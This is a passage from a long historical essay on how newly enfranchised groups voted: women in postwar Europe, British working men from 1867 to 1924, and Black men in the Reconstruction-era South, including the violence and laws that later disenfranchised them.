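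Both views can be right, since a modest gap in a survey can matter when it covers half the electorate. In Frankfurt in the 1950s and 1960s, the Christian Democrats' share was about seven points higher among women than among men, which added roughly three and a half points to the party's total. In the early years of West Germany, the Social Democrats' share was three to five points higher among men. In France, opinion polls suggested that about six in ten women, but only about half of men, chose de Gaulle over the left's François Mitterrand in the presidential run-off of 1965. Dogan estimated that women cast about three-fifths of the Christian Democrats' votes in Italy in the 1950s, and men about three-fifths of the Communists'.

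The claim that women kept the Communists out of power is harder to accept for Italy's 1948 election, when fear of a Communist victory was at its greatest in the period. The Christian Democrats won 48 percent of the vote, and the joint list of Communists and Socialists won 31. If women had been 12 points more likely than men to vote for the Christian Democrats and 10 points less likely to vote for the joint list, the Christian Democrats would still have led among men by about six points.

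### Why nobody took the vote back

In Munich, a ten-point gap between women's and men's votes helped the Catholic parties more than women's votes helped any American party in the 1920s, but it led to no serious campaign for repeal. One reason is that women's suffrage had harmed the parties that demanded it and benefited those that rejected it, as Hartwig noted in a 1927 review of the German counts. Conservatives who had opposed women's votes on principle now depended on them. Social Democrats had reason to regret the reform, but they had argued for equality for decades, and seeking repeal would have meant disowning their own programme.

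The Social Democrats would also have lost voters by repealing women's suffrage. Even where women leaned towards the Catholic parties, hundreds of thousands of them voted Social Democratic, and the party would have had to face these women and their husbands at the next election. Women were a majority of the electorate in Germany and Austria after the First World War, so no legislature was likely to disenfranchise them by ordinary means.

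When women's votes decided an election, the result also did not look like rule by another people. Catholic men in Munich supported the Catholic parties too, though in smaller proportions, so a Social Democratic man who lost to the Centre had lost to a party that included many men like his neighbours. Women lived in the same households as men, so they had no territory where they formed a local majority. Religion and class divided both women and men, as in America, and religion could widen the gap between their votes without turning every dispute into one between women and men.

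Men could still respond by voting differently. Chile counted men's and women's votes separately for most of the twentieth century, and after women gained the vote, men moved further in the opposite direction from women. When existing voters shift like this, a before-and-after comparison can understate how differently the newcomers voted.

Many European women lost a meaningful vote in the 1930s. Hitler and Franco ended free elections for men as well, so women lost it through the destruction of democracy rather than a reversal of women's suffrage.

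### How the gap reversed

In *The Developmental Theory of the Gender Gap* (2000), Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris used surveys from many countries to argue that women in rich countries had moved from the right of men to the left of them. They attributed this to paid work, changing families and weaker religious ties, which they said had altered women's interests and values. Later studies of real ballots support the reversal but disagree about when it happened.

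Vienna counted men's and women's ballots separately from 1954 to 1991. *Gender Gap in Voting* (Köppl–Turyna, 2020) found that men there voted further left than women until 1969, after which women voted further left. French women were no longer a conservative group by 1997, according to *Électrices émancipées recherchent parité politique désespérément* (Sineau, 1998).

In Germany the change came much later. Since 1953 officials have marked a sample of ballots, about 1.9 million in 2025, with the voter's sex and age group, leaving the voter anonymous. The old gap disappeared between the elections of 1969 and 1972. For the next forty years women and men chose parties that were, on average, about equally far to the left, and women did not vote clearly to the left of men until 2017. Surveys had dated the change to the 1990s, but they can mislead, partly because women who vote for the far-right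 AfD seem less willing than men to admit it.

Hudde (2025) reports in *The Gender Gap in Voting Behaviour* that by 2025 every major party left of centre in Germany did better among women, and every major party right of centre did at least slightly better among men. The gap was widest among voters under 25, with 37 percent of women and 18 percent of men choosing the socialist Left party, and 13 percent of women and 25 percent of men choosing the right-wing AfD.

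Hudde attributes the long change partly to the decline of religion, since women had been more religious than men, and to women's entry into paid work. In the 1950s most men had jobs and many belonged to unions, which drew them towards the Social Democrats, while few women had jobs or belonged to unions. Women are now more likely than men to work in the public sector, and young women are more likely than young men to hold a degree. Both are associated with voting for the left. *Party Behaviour and the Gender Voting Gap* (Di Landro, 2025), which draws on three decades of surveys from sixteen Western democracies, also links the gap to women's paid work and to parties' positions on welfare.

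These slow trends cannot explain how quickly Germany changed recently. The gap in left-right voting was about zero in 2013, but in 2021 it was the second largest since the war. It moved the same way in every age group, so the change did not happen because younger voters replaced older ones. Parties and issues must have changed too. The Social Democrats, who had feared women's votes in Bavaria in 1918, had the most female electorate in their history in 2025.

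## Working men in Britain, 1867 to 1924

British working men looked far more likely than women to become a permanent majority bloc, because they outnumbered everyone else and belonged to a single class, while women were divided by class. Parliament gave working men the vote in three main steps over half a century.

Before 1867 the vote depended mostly on property. In towns a man usually had to occupy a building worth at least £10 a year in rent, and because rents varied, the share of men who qualified differed widely between towns. Spychal (2026) finds in *How many people could vote in the UK* that in 1847 at most 25 percent of adult men qualified this way in the London borough of Lambeth, and at most 9 percent in Stoke. Across the United Kingdom, at most 16.6 percent of adult men were on the register under any rule. The true share was probably nearer 15 percent, since some men had a vote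 in several places.

### Three enlargements of the electorate

The Second Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to male householders in the boroughs (towns with their own members of Parliament) and to lodgers who paid £10 a year in rent. In *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, Berlinski and Dewan (2010) estimate that a typical middle-income family paid just under £8 a year in rent, so the earlier £10 threshold for householders had excluded most urban workers. The Third Reform Act of 1884 extended the household vote to the counties, where it reached farm labourers and many miners. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 ended the property test for men.

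| Act | Main groups of men enfranchised | Registered voters before | Registered voters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | Urban working men | 1.14 million (1865) | 2.24 million (1868) |
| 1884 | Farm labourers, miners | About 3 million | 5 to 5.7 million |
| 1918 | Nearly all remaining men | 7.9 million | 21.4 million |

The 1867 row covers England, Wales and Scotland, and comes from Berlinski and Dewan. For 1884, The Victorian Web gives an increase in the electorate from three million to five million. Revision World's *Reform of the electoral system* gives the later figure as 5.7 million, with about 40 percent of men still unable to vote.

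The men who gained the vote under the 1918 Act had never campaigned together. Peplow (2018), in *The Representation of the People Act, 1918*, describes them as a scattered group of men who lived with their parents, had moved house in the past year or lived in barracks. Millions of soldiers were in the last group, and all parties thought it unpatriotic to hold an election without them. The Act lowered the voting age to 19 for servicemen but denied the vote for five years to conscientious objectors who had refused war work. It added about five million men to the register, and a larger number of women over 30.

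### Lowe's prediction

Robert Lowe, a Liberal member of Parliament, made the best-known case against enfranchising working men when he attacked his own party's reform bill in 1866. That March, The Spectator summarised his claim that the lower one went in society, the more venality, drunkenness and violence one found. The magazine was more impressed by his argument that democratic constituencies would put more pressure on their members and be less patient with them than the existing voters were.

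Lowe also predicted that elections would at first become more corrupt. Working men would then realise that they were the majority, stop voting for gentlemen and choose representatives of their own, using trade unions that already had leaders and discipline. In terms of the formula *n*(*d* − *h*), Lowe correctly expected *n* to pass one half, but he also expected *d* to approach 100 percent.

Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated the bill. A year later a minority Conservative government, led in the House of Commons by Benjamin Disraeli, passed a more generous one. Historians disagree about why. Disraeli may have hoped, as Richardson notes, that grateful new voters would support his party. He also enjoyed outdoing his Liberal rival, William Gladstone. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on unrest, including the clashes between reformers and police in Hyde Park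 in 1866, and argue that the rich extended the vote to prevent worse unrest.

Lord Cranborne, a Conservative minister, resigned over the bill. He later became prime minister as Lord Salisbury and led the Conservatives and their allies to victory in 1886, 1895 and 1900, under a wider franchise than the one he had opposed.

### How the new voters behaved in 1868

The Liberals comfortably won the first election under the new rules, which seemed to confirm that the new voters supported them. Berlinski and Dewan tested this by comparing 113 boroughs whose boundaries and number of seats had stayed the same, so that the main change in the rules was the size of the electorate. The electorate barely grew in some boroughs and multiplied several times in others, depending largely on local rents and how many men already had the vote. If the new voters were heavily Liberal, the Liberals should have gained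 most where the electorate grew most. Comparing boroughs removes the effect of any national swing to the Liberals, which would have raised their vote everywhere.

Doubling a borough's electorate was associated with a Liberal vote share about 4 points higher and a Liberal seat share about 4 points lower, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Berlinski and Dewan conclude that the 1867 reform did not cause the Liberal victory.

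That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Only 62 of the boroughs had contested elections in both years, and the margin of error on the Liberal vote share runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 13. Berlinski and Dewan also used a second method to correct for faults in the registers, which gave a Liberal gain of 15 points with an even wider margin. The new voters could have leaned noticeably towards the Liberals without the study detecting it.

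The new voters probably did not vote as a solid bloc. The average electorate in these boroughs more than doubled, and the Liberals had won 63 percent of the vote in 1865. If 95 percent of the new voters had voted Liberal and everyone else had voted as before, the Liberal share would have risen to about 79 percent, but it rose only to 66 percent.

The 1867 Reform Act made elections more competitive. In 1865, 37 percent of boroughs had no contest, because one party took the seats unopposed or the two had agreed to share them. This fell to 23 percent in 1868 and 13 percent in 1874, and it fell furthest where the electorate grew most. The extra candidates in 1868 were Liberals, but by 1874 most were Conservatives, because Disraeli had hired John Gorst to run a central office that supplied candidates to local associations. The Conservatives fought 63 Liberal seats that they had previously left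 uncontested, and won the election.

Sitting members were slower to change their votes in Parliament. Berlinski and Dewan studied votes on a bill to abolish church rates, a local property tax that supported the Church of England and was disliked by many poorer voters. Of 100 borough members who opposed the bill in 1866, 38 abstained in 1867, as reform approached. But members whose electorates were about to grow most were no more likely than the others to drop their opposition.

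The 1867 Act also seems to have reduced violent conflict in the towns. In *Ballot or Bullet*, Rohner and Saia compared cities by how many men the Act enfranchised and found less of it around the 1868 election where more men had gained the vote. They attribute much of the effect to faster economic growth.

### Secret ballots and controlled votes

Lowe's warning about corruption had some basis, because men voted in public until 1872. A voter declared his choice aloud and a clerk wrote it down. Printers often published the resulting pollbooks, so a landlord or employer could look up how each of his tenants or workers had voted. The historian H. J. Hanham, whom Berlinski and Dewan quote, wrote that tenant farmers generally voted with their landlord, partly from custom and partly because they depended on his goodwill. In 1865, 67 percent of county members took their seats without a contest, compared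 with 39 percent of borough members. In Ireland some landlords had created voters among their tenants to use their votes.

When one person controls another's vote, enfranchising the second person gives the first an extra vote. The newcomers' *d* then measures what landlords want.

The Ballot Act of 1872 weakened this control by making the vote secret. Each voter now marked a paper alone and put it in a box. A landlord could still threaten him and a candidate could still pay him, but neither could check how he had voted. Anyone could still see who had gone to the polls, so an agent could pay a known opponent to stay at home. A candidate could also still buy drinks for a whole town. Bribery remained common in the election of 1880.

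The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Act of 1883 limited what a candidate could spend, restricted the hiring of election workers and set stiffer penalties for bribery. A candidate could also lose his seat for what his agents did. Candidates' declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in 1880 to about £1 million in 1885, although the electorate had grown by more than half. UK Parliament credits the Act with effectively ending serious corruption in British elections. Larger electorates must have helped too, since bribing 6,000 voters costs far more than bribing 2,500.

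The secret ballot protected tenants who disagreed with their landlords, but many tenants evidently agreed with theirs. The Conservatives won the first general election after the Ballot Act, in 1874.

### The Conservative working man

Historians often estimate that about a third of working men voted Conservative, but the evidence for this is indirect. Pollbooks recorded individual votes, sometimes with the voter's occupation. The historian John Vincent studied them and found that class did little to determine how Victorians voted, and that local and symbolic issues counted for more. But the Ballot Act ended pollbooks, and opinion polls did not reach Britain until the late 1930s. Surveys in the 1950s and 1960s regularly found that about a third of manual workers voted Conservative, and writers have applied that figure to the earlier period.

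The October 1924 election result suggests that many working-class voters supported the Conservatives. The party won about 47 percent of the vote, while manual workers and their families made up roughly three-quarters of the population. If turnout was equal across classes, the Conservatives would have needed 29 percent of the working-class vote even if everyone else had voted for them. If a fifth of the better-off voted for other parties, the figure rises to 36 percent. Estimates for the 1870s and 1880s are less certain because the share of workers among voters is less certain.

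The Conservatives sought working men's votes through a national union of local associations, founded in 1867, and through Conservative working men's clubs in many towns. After the 1883 Act restricted paid election workers, the party needed volunteers and found many in the Primrose League, which a group of Conservatives founded that year. For a small subscription, the League offered teas, fêtes, lantern shows and a medieval-sounding rank. It admitted women, who did much of the canvassing decades before they could vote in parliamentary elections. It claimed over a million members by the early 1890s, though this included people who had lapsed.

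Religion mattered most in places such as Lancashire, where many Protestant workers resented Irish Catholic immigrants. In 1868 Gladstone campaigned to end the privileges of the Protestant Church of Ireland. The Conservatives gained ground in Lancashire while losing nationally, and Gladstone lost a county contest there. The Conservatives also presented themselves as defenders of the Crown, the army and the empire, and after 1886 they opposed self-government for Ireland. They defended the pub against Liberals who wanted to restrict drinking. Disraeli's government also offered a practical benefit in 1875, when it gave trade unions legal protection for peaceful picketing.

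Each of these divisions cut across class. A Protestant docker in Liverpool was on the same side of a wage dispute as the Catholic docker beside him, but on most other election questions he was closer to his employer.

### Conservative parties and stable democracy

The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt built a general theory on this history in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017). He argues that democracy lasted where the parties of wealth and privilege could compete for votes under a wide franchise. Rich people who expect their party to win some elections can accept losing others, but without that prospect they have a reason to look for ways around elections. The Harvard Gazette (2018) lists Britain, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium among the countries that fit the successful pattern, and Germany, Spain and Italy among those with weak or divided conservative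 parties.

His main contrast is between Britain and Germany. British Conservatives had a national organisation that survived heavy defeats and returned them to office. German conservatives relied on sympathetic officials, on landowners' power over rural workers, and in Prussia on a franchise that weighted votes by the tax each man paid. The revolution of 1918 ended that franchise and much of the official help, leaving the conservative German National People's Party with little organisation of its own to rely on. The newspaper owner Alfred Hugenberg took over the party in 1928, and by 1933 he had led it into a coalition with Hitler.

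Saxony, then a kingdom within the German Empire, shows what frightened conservatives could do. *On Unsettled Democratization* (Ross, 2018) reviews Ziblatt's book and *Red Saxony*, James Retallack's history of elections there. In 1896 the Saxon parliament adopted a tax-weighted franchise like Prussia's to keep out the Social Democrats, who had lost all their seats in it by 1901. In 1903, under the equal male suffrage used for national elections, the party won 22 of Saxony's 23 seats in the Reichstag.

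Ziblatt also cites as evidence that the London stock exchange hardly reacted to the Acts of 1867 and 1884, according to Harvard Magazine's *Review of Daniel Ziblatt, “Conservative Political Parties”*. He takes this as a sign that the rich had stopped fearing democracy, but investors may equally have expected the Acts to pass.

The political scientist Jørgen Møller has suggested that Denmark is a difficult case for Ziblatt's theory that strong conservative parties help make democracy stable. Danish conservatives governed for years against the elected lower house and then fell to 8 of its 114 seats in 1901, yet Denmark became a stable democracy. Ziblatt could answer that Danish landowners still had a strong position in the upper house. Another problem for the theory is that the British Conservatives' strength was partly a result of enfranchisement, since they built much of their organisation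 after 1867 in response to the new voters. They had 17 years to build it before the next large group arrived, whereas Germany gave all men over 25 the vote for the Reichstag at once. Britain's gradual admission of working men may explain both the strong party and the stable democracy.

### A Labour government

The working-class party that Lowe had predicted took office 58 years after his speech. In the election of December 1923 the Conservatives won 258 seats and lost their majority, while Labour, which the trade unions had helped to found, won 191. Some Conservatives and newspapers wanted the two older parties to combine to keep Labour out. The Liberal leader, H. H. Asquith, refused. He reasoned that if the country was ever to try a Labour government, it could hardly do so under safer conditions, because the other parties could remove it at any time.

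George V appointed Ramsay MacDonald prime minister in January 1924, and wondered in his diary what Queen Victoria would have thought. MacDonald's government subsidised council housing, balanced the budget and did not pursue Labour's proposed levy on large fortunes. After nine months the Conservatives and Liberals defeated it in the Commons, and it called an election. Labour won a million more votes than in 1923, but the Conservatives won more than 400 seats, and MacDonald left office.

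## Black men in the American South, 1867 to 1908

Parliament admitted British working men in stages over half a century, and the Conservatives learned to win many of their votes. In 1867 the United States Congress gave the vote to Black men across the defeated Confederate states within a few months. Most of them had been slaves two years earlier, and most of the white men who already voted there opposed the change. By 1908 white Southerners had taken the vote back from nearly all of them.

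### How Black men gained the vote

The Civil War ended in 1865 and freed about four million people. President Andrew Johnson let white Southerners form new state governments without giving Black men the vote. Several of these governments passed "Black Codes", laws that pushed freed people into yearly labour contracts and let officials arrest those without work as vagrants.

After winning large majorities in Congress in 1866, Republicans passed the First Reconstruction Act over President Johnson's veto in March 1867. The act replaced his policy and put ten of the eleven former Confederate states under military command; Tennessee had already rejoined the Union. To regain its seats in Congress, a state had to hold a convention elected by men of all races, adopt a constitution that kept their right to vote, and ratify the Fourteenth Amendment, which protected civil rights. According to Equal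 Justice Initiative's *Military Reconstruction*, three later acts authorised the generals to register voters and hold the elections.

The officials who registered voters had to swear that they had never aided the Confederacy, which ruled out most local white men. In Bossier Parish, a county in north-western Louisiana, the head of the registration board found no more than twenty white men who could take the oath, and one of them was murdered soon after his appointment (De Vries, 2015, *The Politics of Terror*).

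Some Republicans wanted equal rights on principle. But the usual explanation, according to *Let Our Ballots Secure What Our Bullets Have Won*, is that the party feared a restored white South would put the Democrats in power. Emancipation had increased that danger because the Constitution had counted only three-fifths of slaves when it allocated seats in Congress. Freed people would count in full, so the Southern states would return with more seats than before. This fits Teele's argument that politicians extend the vote when they expect to gain from it. But the politicians who expected to gain were in Washington, and the new voters lived in the South among politicians who expected to lose.

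Northern voters were less supportive of Black suffrage in their own states, and Ohio rejected it in an 1867 referendum. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, extended the ban on racial exclusion to the North but did not forbid poll taxes or literacy tests.

About 700,000 Black men and somewhat fewer white men registered in the ten states in 1867, though published counts differ. Black men were a majority of registered voters in Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina. White registration was low partly because the law barred former officeholders who had joined the rebellion, and partly because other white men refused to register.

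According to the Equal Justice Initiative, 258 of the 1,027 delegates to the state conventions were Black. Black delegates were a majority in South Carolina, nearly half in Louisiana and more than a third in Florida. Over the next decade, Mississippi sent two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, to the United States Senate, and South Carolina's lower house had a Black majority. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2025) reports that well over a thousand Black men held office in the former Confederacy, and suggests that Black local officials probably mattered more to most freed people than Black congressmen did.

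### A nearly unanimous vote

Virginia's election of October 1867 is one of the few in which officials reported Black and white votes separately. Voters chose whether to hold a constitutional convention, which the Republicans wanted. About 92,500 Black men voted for it and 638 against. About 14,800 white men voted for it and 61,200 against.

Black men cast 55 percent of the votes (*n*), and 99 percent of them supported the convention (*d*), compared with 19.5 percent of white voters (*h*). Black men's votes therefore raised support by *n*(*d* − *h*), or 44 points, to 63 percent. In 1928, women's votes raised the Republican share by about 1.5 points in the ten states that Corder and Wolbrecht studied.

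White men also voted as a bloc. In Louisiana's Rapides Parish, 960 white men voted on the new state constitution in April 1868, and only 19 supported it, nearly all of them candidates for office. The local Democratic newspaper had urged white men to carry their ballots openly, so that everyone could identify the Republicans among them.

Black men had plain reasons to vote Republican. The party had led the war against the slaveholders' rebellion and then given Black men the vote, which the Democrats promised to take away. In Bossier Parish, the Democratic platform of February 1868 conceded freed people equal protection of person and property but opposed letting them vote or sit on juries.

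Organisation turned this preference into high turnout. The Union League, a club Northerners had founded during the war, paid for Black Southerners to travel between communities and explain how to register and vote (Masur and Downs, *Our Fragile Democracy*, 2022). League chapters often met in churches, the largest institutions that freed people controlled, and more than a hundred Black ministers won seats in state legislatures. In Brazos County, Texas, a minister named George Brooks led the local chapter and helped organise an armed guard when disguised white men threatened the chapter. White attackers murdered him in 1868.

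Some Democrats at first expected to control the new voters. Newspapers in north-western Louisiana told white men to register and vote, confident that employers could direct their former slaves. When employers failed to do so, Democrats in Rapides Parish held barbecues with Black and white speakers. Black families came and ate, but nearly all the men still voted Republican. One explained that white people might "feed you with the corn and choke you with the cob".

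The Democrats did better where Black voters had little hope of winning. In Bienville Parish, where the two races were almost equal in number, an official estimated that 90 percent of freedmen had joined Democratic clubs by July 1868. Other freedmen told an inspector that they would vote Democratic to save themselves. De Vries concludes that they supported the Democrats in return for safety and work. Some Democrats disliked courting Black voters, and one told Congress that he would not stoop to it.

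Black communities also pressured members who supported the Democrats. Congregations expelled some Black Democrats, and some women threatened to leave husbands who voted for the party. In October 1876 Martin Delany, a Black former army officer who supported the Democratic candidate for governor of South Carolina, tried to speak at Cainhoy, near Charleston. Black Republicans shouted him down, and several people, most of them white, were killed in the gunfight that followed.

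Each party printed its own ballots, so bystanders could often see which one a man carried. This exposed Black Republicans to pressure from employers, and Black Democrats to pressure from neighbours. The neighbours' influence probably made the large Republican majority among Black voters look even larger, but Black men already had good reason to reject the Democrats, who wanted to disenfranchise them.

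### Land, labour and taxes

The two groups also had opposing economic interests. Many freed people had hoped for their own land, but Johnson returned most confiscated plantations to their former owners. In the cotton districts, planters kept the land and many Black families became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot for a season and gave the owner a large share of the crop.

A dismissed man could lose his home and his share of the harvest as well as his wages. Around Shreveport in August 1868, planters had less work to offer because the crops were already growing. Labourers determined to vote Republican struggled to stay on the land long enough to harvest crops that were partly theirs.

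Local justices of the peace heard disputes over wages, and sheriffs chose whom to arrest. Republicans used public office to support labourers' wage claims and to tax wealthy landholders, including former slaveholders, to pay for public schools and hospitals. Frieden and colleagues find that places where Black and Republican candidates did well had higher property taxes, mainly for schools, and more Black children in school.

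Opponents of Black suffrage formed associations of "taxpayers" and said they objected to ignorance and corruption, not race. In Washington, D.C., such a group persuaded Congress to replace much of the elected city government with appointed officials after Black men began voting there. Some Republican governments, notably in South Carolina and Louisiana, were corrupt. But the Mississippi government that Democrats overthrew in 1875 was comparatively honest, so corruption cannot explain the whole campaign.

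Southern politics could have divided along lines other than race. Many poorer white farmers outside the plantation districts had opposed secession, and some had fought for the Union. Frieden and colleagues observe that even if these men cared little about Black civil rights, they could see that Republicans needed Black votes to win. Democrats used violence against this potential alliance, threatening, beating and sometimes killing white Republicans as well as Black ones.

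### The terror of 1868

The Ku Klux Klan began in Tennessee soon after the war and spread across the South in 1868. In Louisiana a similar organisation, the Knights of the White Camelia, included planters, editors and politicians. Many members said it was purely social. One newspaper editor reluctantly told Congress that its oath bound him to keep political affairs out of Black hands.

De Vries finds that white Democrats in north-western Louisiana tested these methods in the state election of April 1868, which most historians describe as quiet. In Caddo Parish, Black registered voters outnumbered white ones by about 2,200. Armed men guarded the roads into Shreveport, and others tied up the ferries to keep Black voters out of town. About half of the 3,000 registered Black men did not vote, and about a third of the rest voted against the new constitution, which lost in the parish by about 500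 votes.

Violence grew before the November presidential election between the Republican Ulysses Grant and the Democrat Horatio Seymour. In late September a drunken white man from Arkansas fired at an elderly freedman on Shady Grove plantation in Bossier Parish. Freedmen seized the gunman, but local white men had him released. He came back with companions who killed several Black men. Freedmen then captured and shot two young white men who had helped to free him. Over the following weeks, white bands killed dozens of Black people, perhaps more than a hundred.

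The Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped former slaves, estimated in a report that more than 200 people died in St. Landry Parish. The table compares Republican strength in several places before the violence with the votes officials reported for Grant. The figures for St. Landry and St. Bernard come from The Reconstruction Era's *Political Violence and the Suppression of the Black Vote in 1868*.

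| Place | Earlier Republican strength | Republican votes, November 1868 |
|---|---|---|
| Caddo, Louisiana | Won by 1,828 votes, September 1867 | 1 |
| DeSoto, Louisiana | Won by 1,354 votes, September 1867 | 0 |
| Winn, Louisiana | 232 votes, April 1868 | 43 |
| St. Landry, Louisiana | 2,102 registered Republicans | 0 |
| St. Bernard, Louisiana | 679 registered Republicans | 1 |
| Columbia County, Georgia | 1,222 votes, April 1868 | 1 |

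Not all the missing Republicans stayed at home. Of St. Landry's 5,113 registered voters, 3,011 were not Republicans, yet officials reported 4,616 Democratic votes, so at least 1,605 must have come from registered Republicans or from fraud. In Caddo, white men murdered Sam Watson, who had cast the only Republican vote.

Georgia's legislature expelled its Black members in September 1868, arguing that the right to vote did not include the right to hold office. Later that month, white men in the town of Camilla fired on a Republican procession and killed about a dozen Black people. Grant won the presidency but lost Georgia and Louisiana. Congress put Georgia back under military rule in 1869 and made it restore the Black legislators.

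### The Klan and the Enforcement Acts

The Klan chose many of its victims for their political work. Masur and Downs report that at least a tenth of the Black delegates to the constitutional conventions were victims of violence, including seven who were killed. In North Carolina, Wyatt Outlaw helped found a Black church and school and organised Republican voters. In February 1870 more than a hundred white men dragged him from his home and hanged him in the courthouse square.

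Republicans in Congress answered with the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871, which made it a federal crime to conspire to deny people their constitutional rights. The third and last of them, the Ku Klux Klan Act of April 1871, let the president suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, and Grant did so in part of South Carolina. The new Department of Justice brought many Klansmen to trial. Federal prosecution mattered because local white juries seldom convicted white men for killing Black people.

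The policy worked for a time. Frieden and colleagues date the Klan's suppression to 1872. Gray and Jenkins (2024) report in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* that Grant won eight of the eleven former Confederate states in that year's presidential election. With some protection, Black voters and their white allies could win across most of the region.

### Colfax, Mississippi and South Carolina

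Louisiana's 1872 election ended with two rival governments, each claiming to have won. In April 1873 Black and white Republicans took refuge in the courthouse at Colfax, in a parish whose boundaries Republicans had drawn to produce a Black majority. White Democrats attacked, shot people running out when the building caught fire, and killed dozens of prisoners. Most historians estimate that between 60 and just over 100 Black people died. Three white men also died.

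Apologists for the attack later said that the Black men had threatened to kill white people "from the cradle up". De Vries traces the phrase to a Louisiana newspaper in 1868. A few months later, witnesses repeated it in a case against freedmen accused of planning a revolt. Apologists used such rumours to present attacks on Black voters as self-defence.

A financial panic that began in the autumn of 1873 weakened the federal response. Democrats won the House of Representatives a year later and threatened to impeach Grant if he used soldiers to protect freed people. In Louisiana the White League, a Democratic paramilitary force, drove the Republican governor from office in 1874, and the army had to restore him.

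In 1875, under what became known as the Mississippi Plan, Mississippi's Democrats organised openly as armed companies, broke up Republican meetings and warned labourers that they would lose their jobs if they voted Republican. After a fight at a Republican rally in Clinton, white bands killed at least thirty Black people. The governor asked for troops, but President Grant's attorney general opposed the request, and Grant, who feared that intervention would lose his party votes in the North, acted too late.

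In Yazoo County, which had a Black majority, the Republican candidate for governor won by 1,800 votes in 1873. In 1875 the Democrats won the county by 4,044 votes to seven. Statewide, the Democrats took the legislature and forced the governor to resign.

South Carolina's Democrats copied the plan in 1876. In July white men attacked a Black militia company at Hamburg and shot several captives. Mounted Democrats known as Red Shirts surrounded Republican meetings during the campaign, and in Edgefield County the reported votes exceeded the number of eligible voters. The Democrat Wade Hampton, a former Confederate general, led by about 1,100 votes out of more than 180,000. Both parties claimed victory and formed governments.

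In April 1877 Rutherford Hayes, the new Republican president, withdrew the soldiers guarding the State House, and Hampton took office. By then Democrats controlled all eleven former Confederate states.

### What federal troops changed

The army was never large enough to guard every polling place. The number of soldiers in the South fell to 11,000 by the end of 1869, and most Black voters lived in scattered rural communities. Researchers can therefore compare places that had soldiers nearby with places that did not.

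Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso (2021), in *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, matched the locations of army posts with the home counties of Black convention delegates and legislators. They followed the same counties over successive elections as posts opened and closed. The presence of troops made Black candidates more likely to be elected, and it reinforced the effect of the Freedmen's Bureau.

Troops were not stationed at random. The army may have sent them where it expected trouble or where many Black people lived, so simple comparisons of places with and without troops are suspect. Chacón and colleagues reduced the problem by using the rapid withdrawal of troops. According to Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, the number of posts fell from about 200 in 1871 to 70 in 1876, mostly because Congress cut the size of the force. Closures made for national reasons are better evidence of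 the troops' effect than closures prompted by local conditions.

Frieden and colleagues measured how many soldiers could readily reach each county, allowing for railways and cavalry, and averaged this over the months since May 1865. Counties with more soldiers or a Bureau office tended to have more registered Black voters, more Republican votes and more Black officials. The link was weaker in cotton counties. Planters there kept most of the land, and few workers had the bargaining power of sugar workers, who could ruin a crop by stopping work at harvest. Frieden and colleagues do not claim that soldiers caused all the difference, since their checks show that larger garrisons went to counties with larger Black populations.

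Comparisons between counties may also exaggerate the army's effect on the South as a whole. De Vries found that white militants reduced their activity where soldiers were stationed and increased it elsewhere. If soldiers drove some violence into another county, that county's losses would widen the gap between the two.

Protection could also create resentment. Political Science Now's *Black Troops, White Rage, and Political Violence in the Postbellum American South* summarises a study that found more anti-Black violence in counties where Black troops had served than in other counties, for decades after the occupation.

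### From force to law

The Supreme Court had already weakened the federal laws that might have replaced the soldiers. Prosecutors charged nearly a hundred men over the Colfax massacre and convicted three. In *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), the Court overturned those convictions, holding that the Fourteenth Amendment restricted states, not private individuals. That left the job of punishing mobs mainly to state governments, many of which the mobs' allies now controlled.

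Black men lost the vote gradually after 1877. Many kept voting into the 1890s, though officials often miscounted their ballots or moved polling places away from their neighbourhoods. In the cotton districts, landowners had such power over sharecroppers that they could deliver large Democratic majorities from counties with many Black voters. As in rural Britain before the secret ballot, giving a dependent labourer the vote could in effect give his landlord another one.

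Some states also began to restrict voting by law. Georgia and Virginia adopted poll taxes soon after Reconstruction, although Virginia repealed its tax for a time. South Carolina's "eight-box" law of 1882 required a voter to put a separate ballot for each office into the correct box, and he could lose his vote if he made a mistake. Republican votes in the state fell from 58,071 in 1880 to 13,740 in 1888.

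In 1890 Republicans in Congress nearly passed a law to protect voting in federal elections, but Southern Democrats blocked it in the Senate. Mississippi adopted a new constitution that year to keep Black men from voting, and other states followed with their own restrictions over the next two decades, ending with Georgia's literacy test in 1908. The main restrictions did not mention race, because the Fifteenth Amendment forbade denying the vote on that basis.

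- A poll tax usually cost one or two dollars a year, or roughly $30 to $60 in 2022 money. A voter had to pay months in advance and show the receipt at the election. Some states also made him pay for earlier years that he had missed.
- A literacy test usually required a voter to read or explain part of the state constitution. The registrar alone judged the answer, so he could pass a white man and fail a Black man who had answered equally well.
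- Louisiana and some other states added a grandfather clause, which excused men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867. Almost no Black Southerner qualified.

Secret-ballot laws worked differently in the South than in Britain. The old party ballots had colours or symbols that a man who could not read would recognise. Several Southern states replaced them with plain official ballots and prohibited help in marking them. In 1900 about half of Black Southerners were illiterate, as were many poor white men.

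The sponsors of these laws stated their purpose openly. The chairman of Alabama's 1901 constitutional convention said that the state had disenfranchised Black men by "doubtful methods" and would now do it by law. Supporters also presented the laws as a cure for electoral fraud, though Democrats had committed much of it themselves.

In the 1890s, Black Republicans and dissatisfied white farmers formed an alliance and won control of North Carolina, which gave the state's Democrats a particular reason to restrict voting. Democrats recovered power in 1898 with a campaign of white supremacy and intimidation. In Wilmington, a mob of more than 2,000 white men then attacked Black homes and businesses, killed between 15 and 60 people, and installed a new city government. The state adopted a poll tax and a literacy test for voters in 1900.

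### Law or violence?

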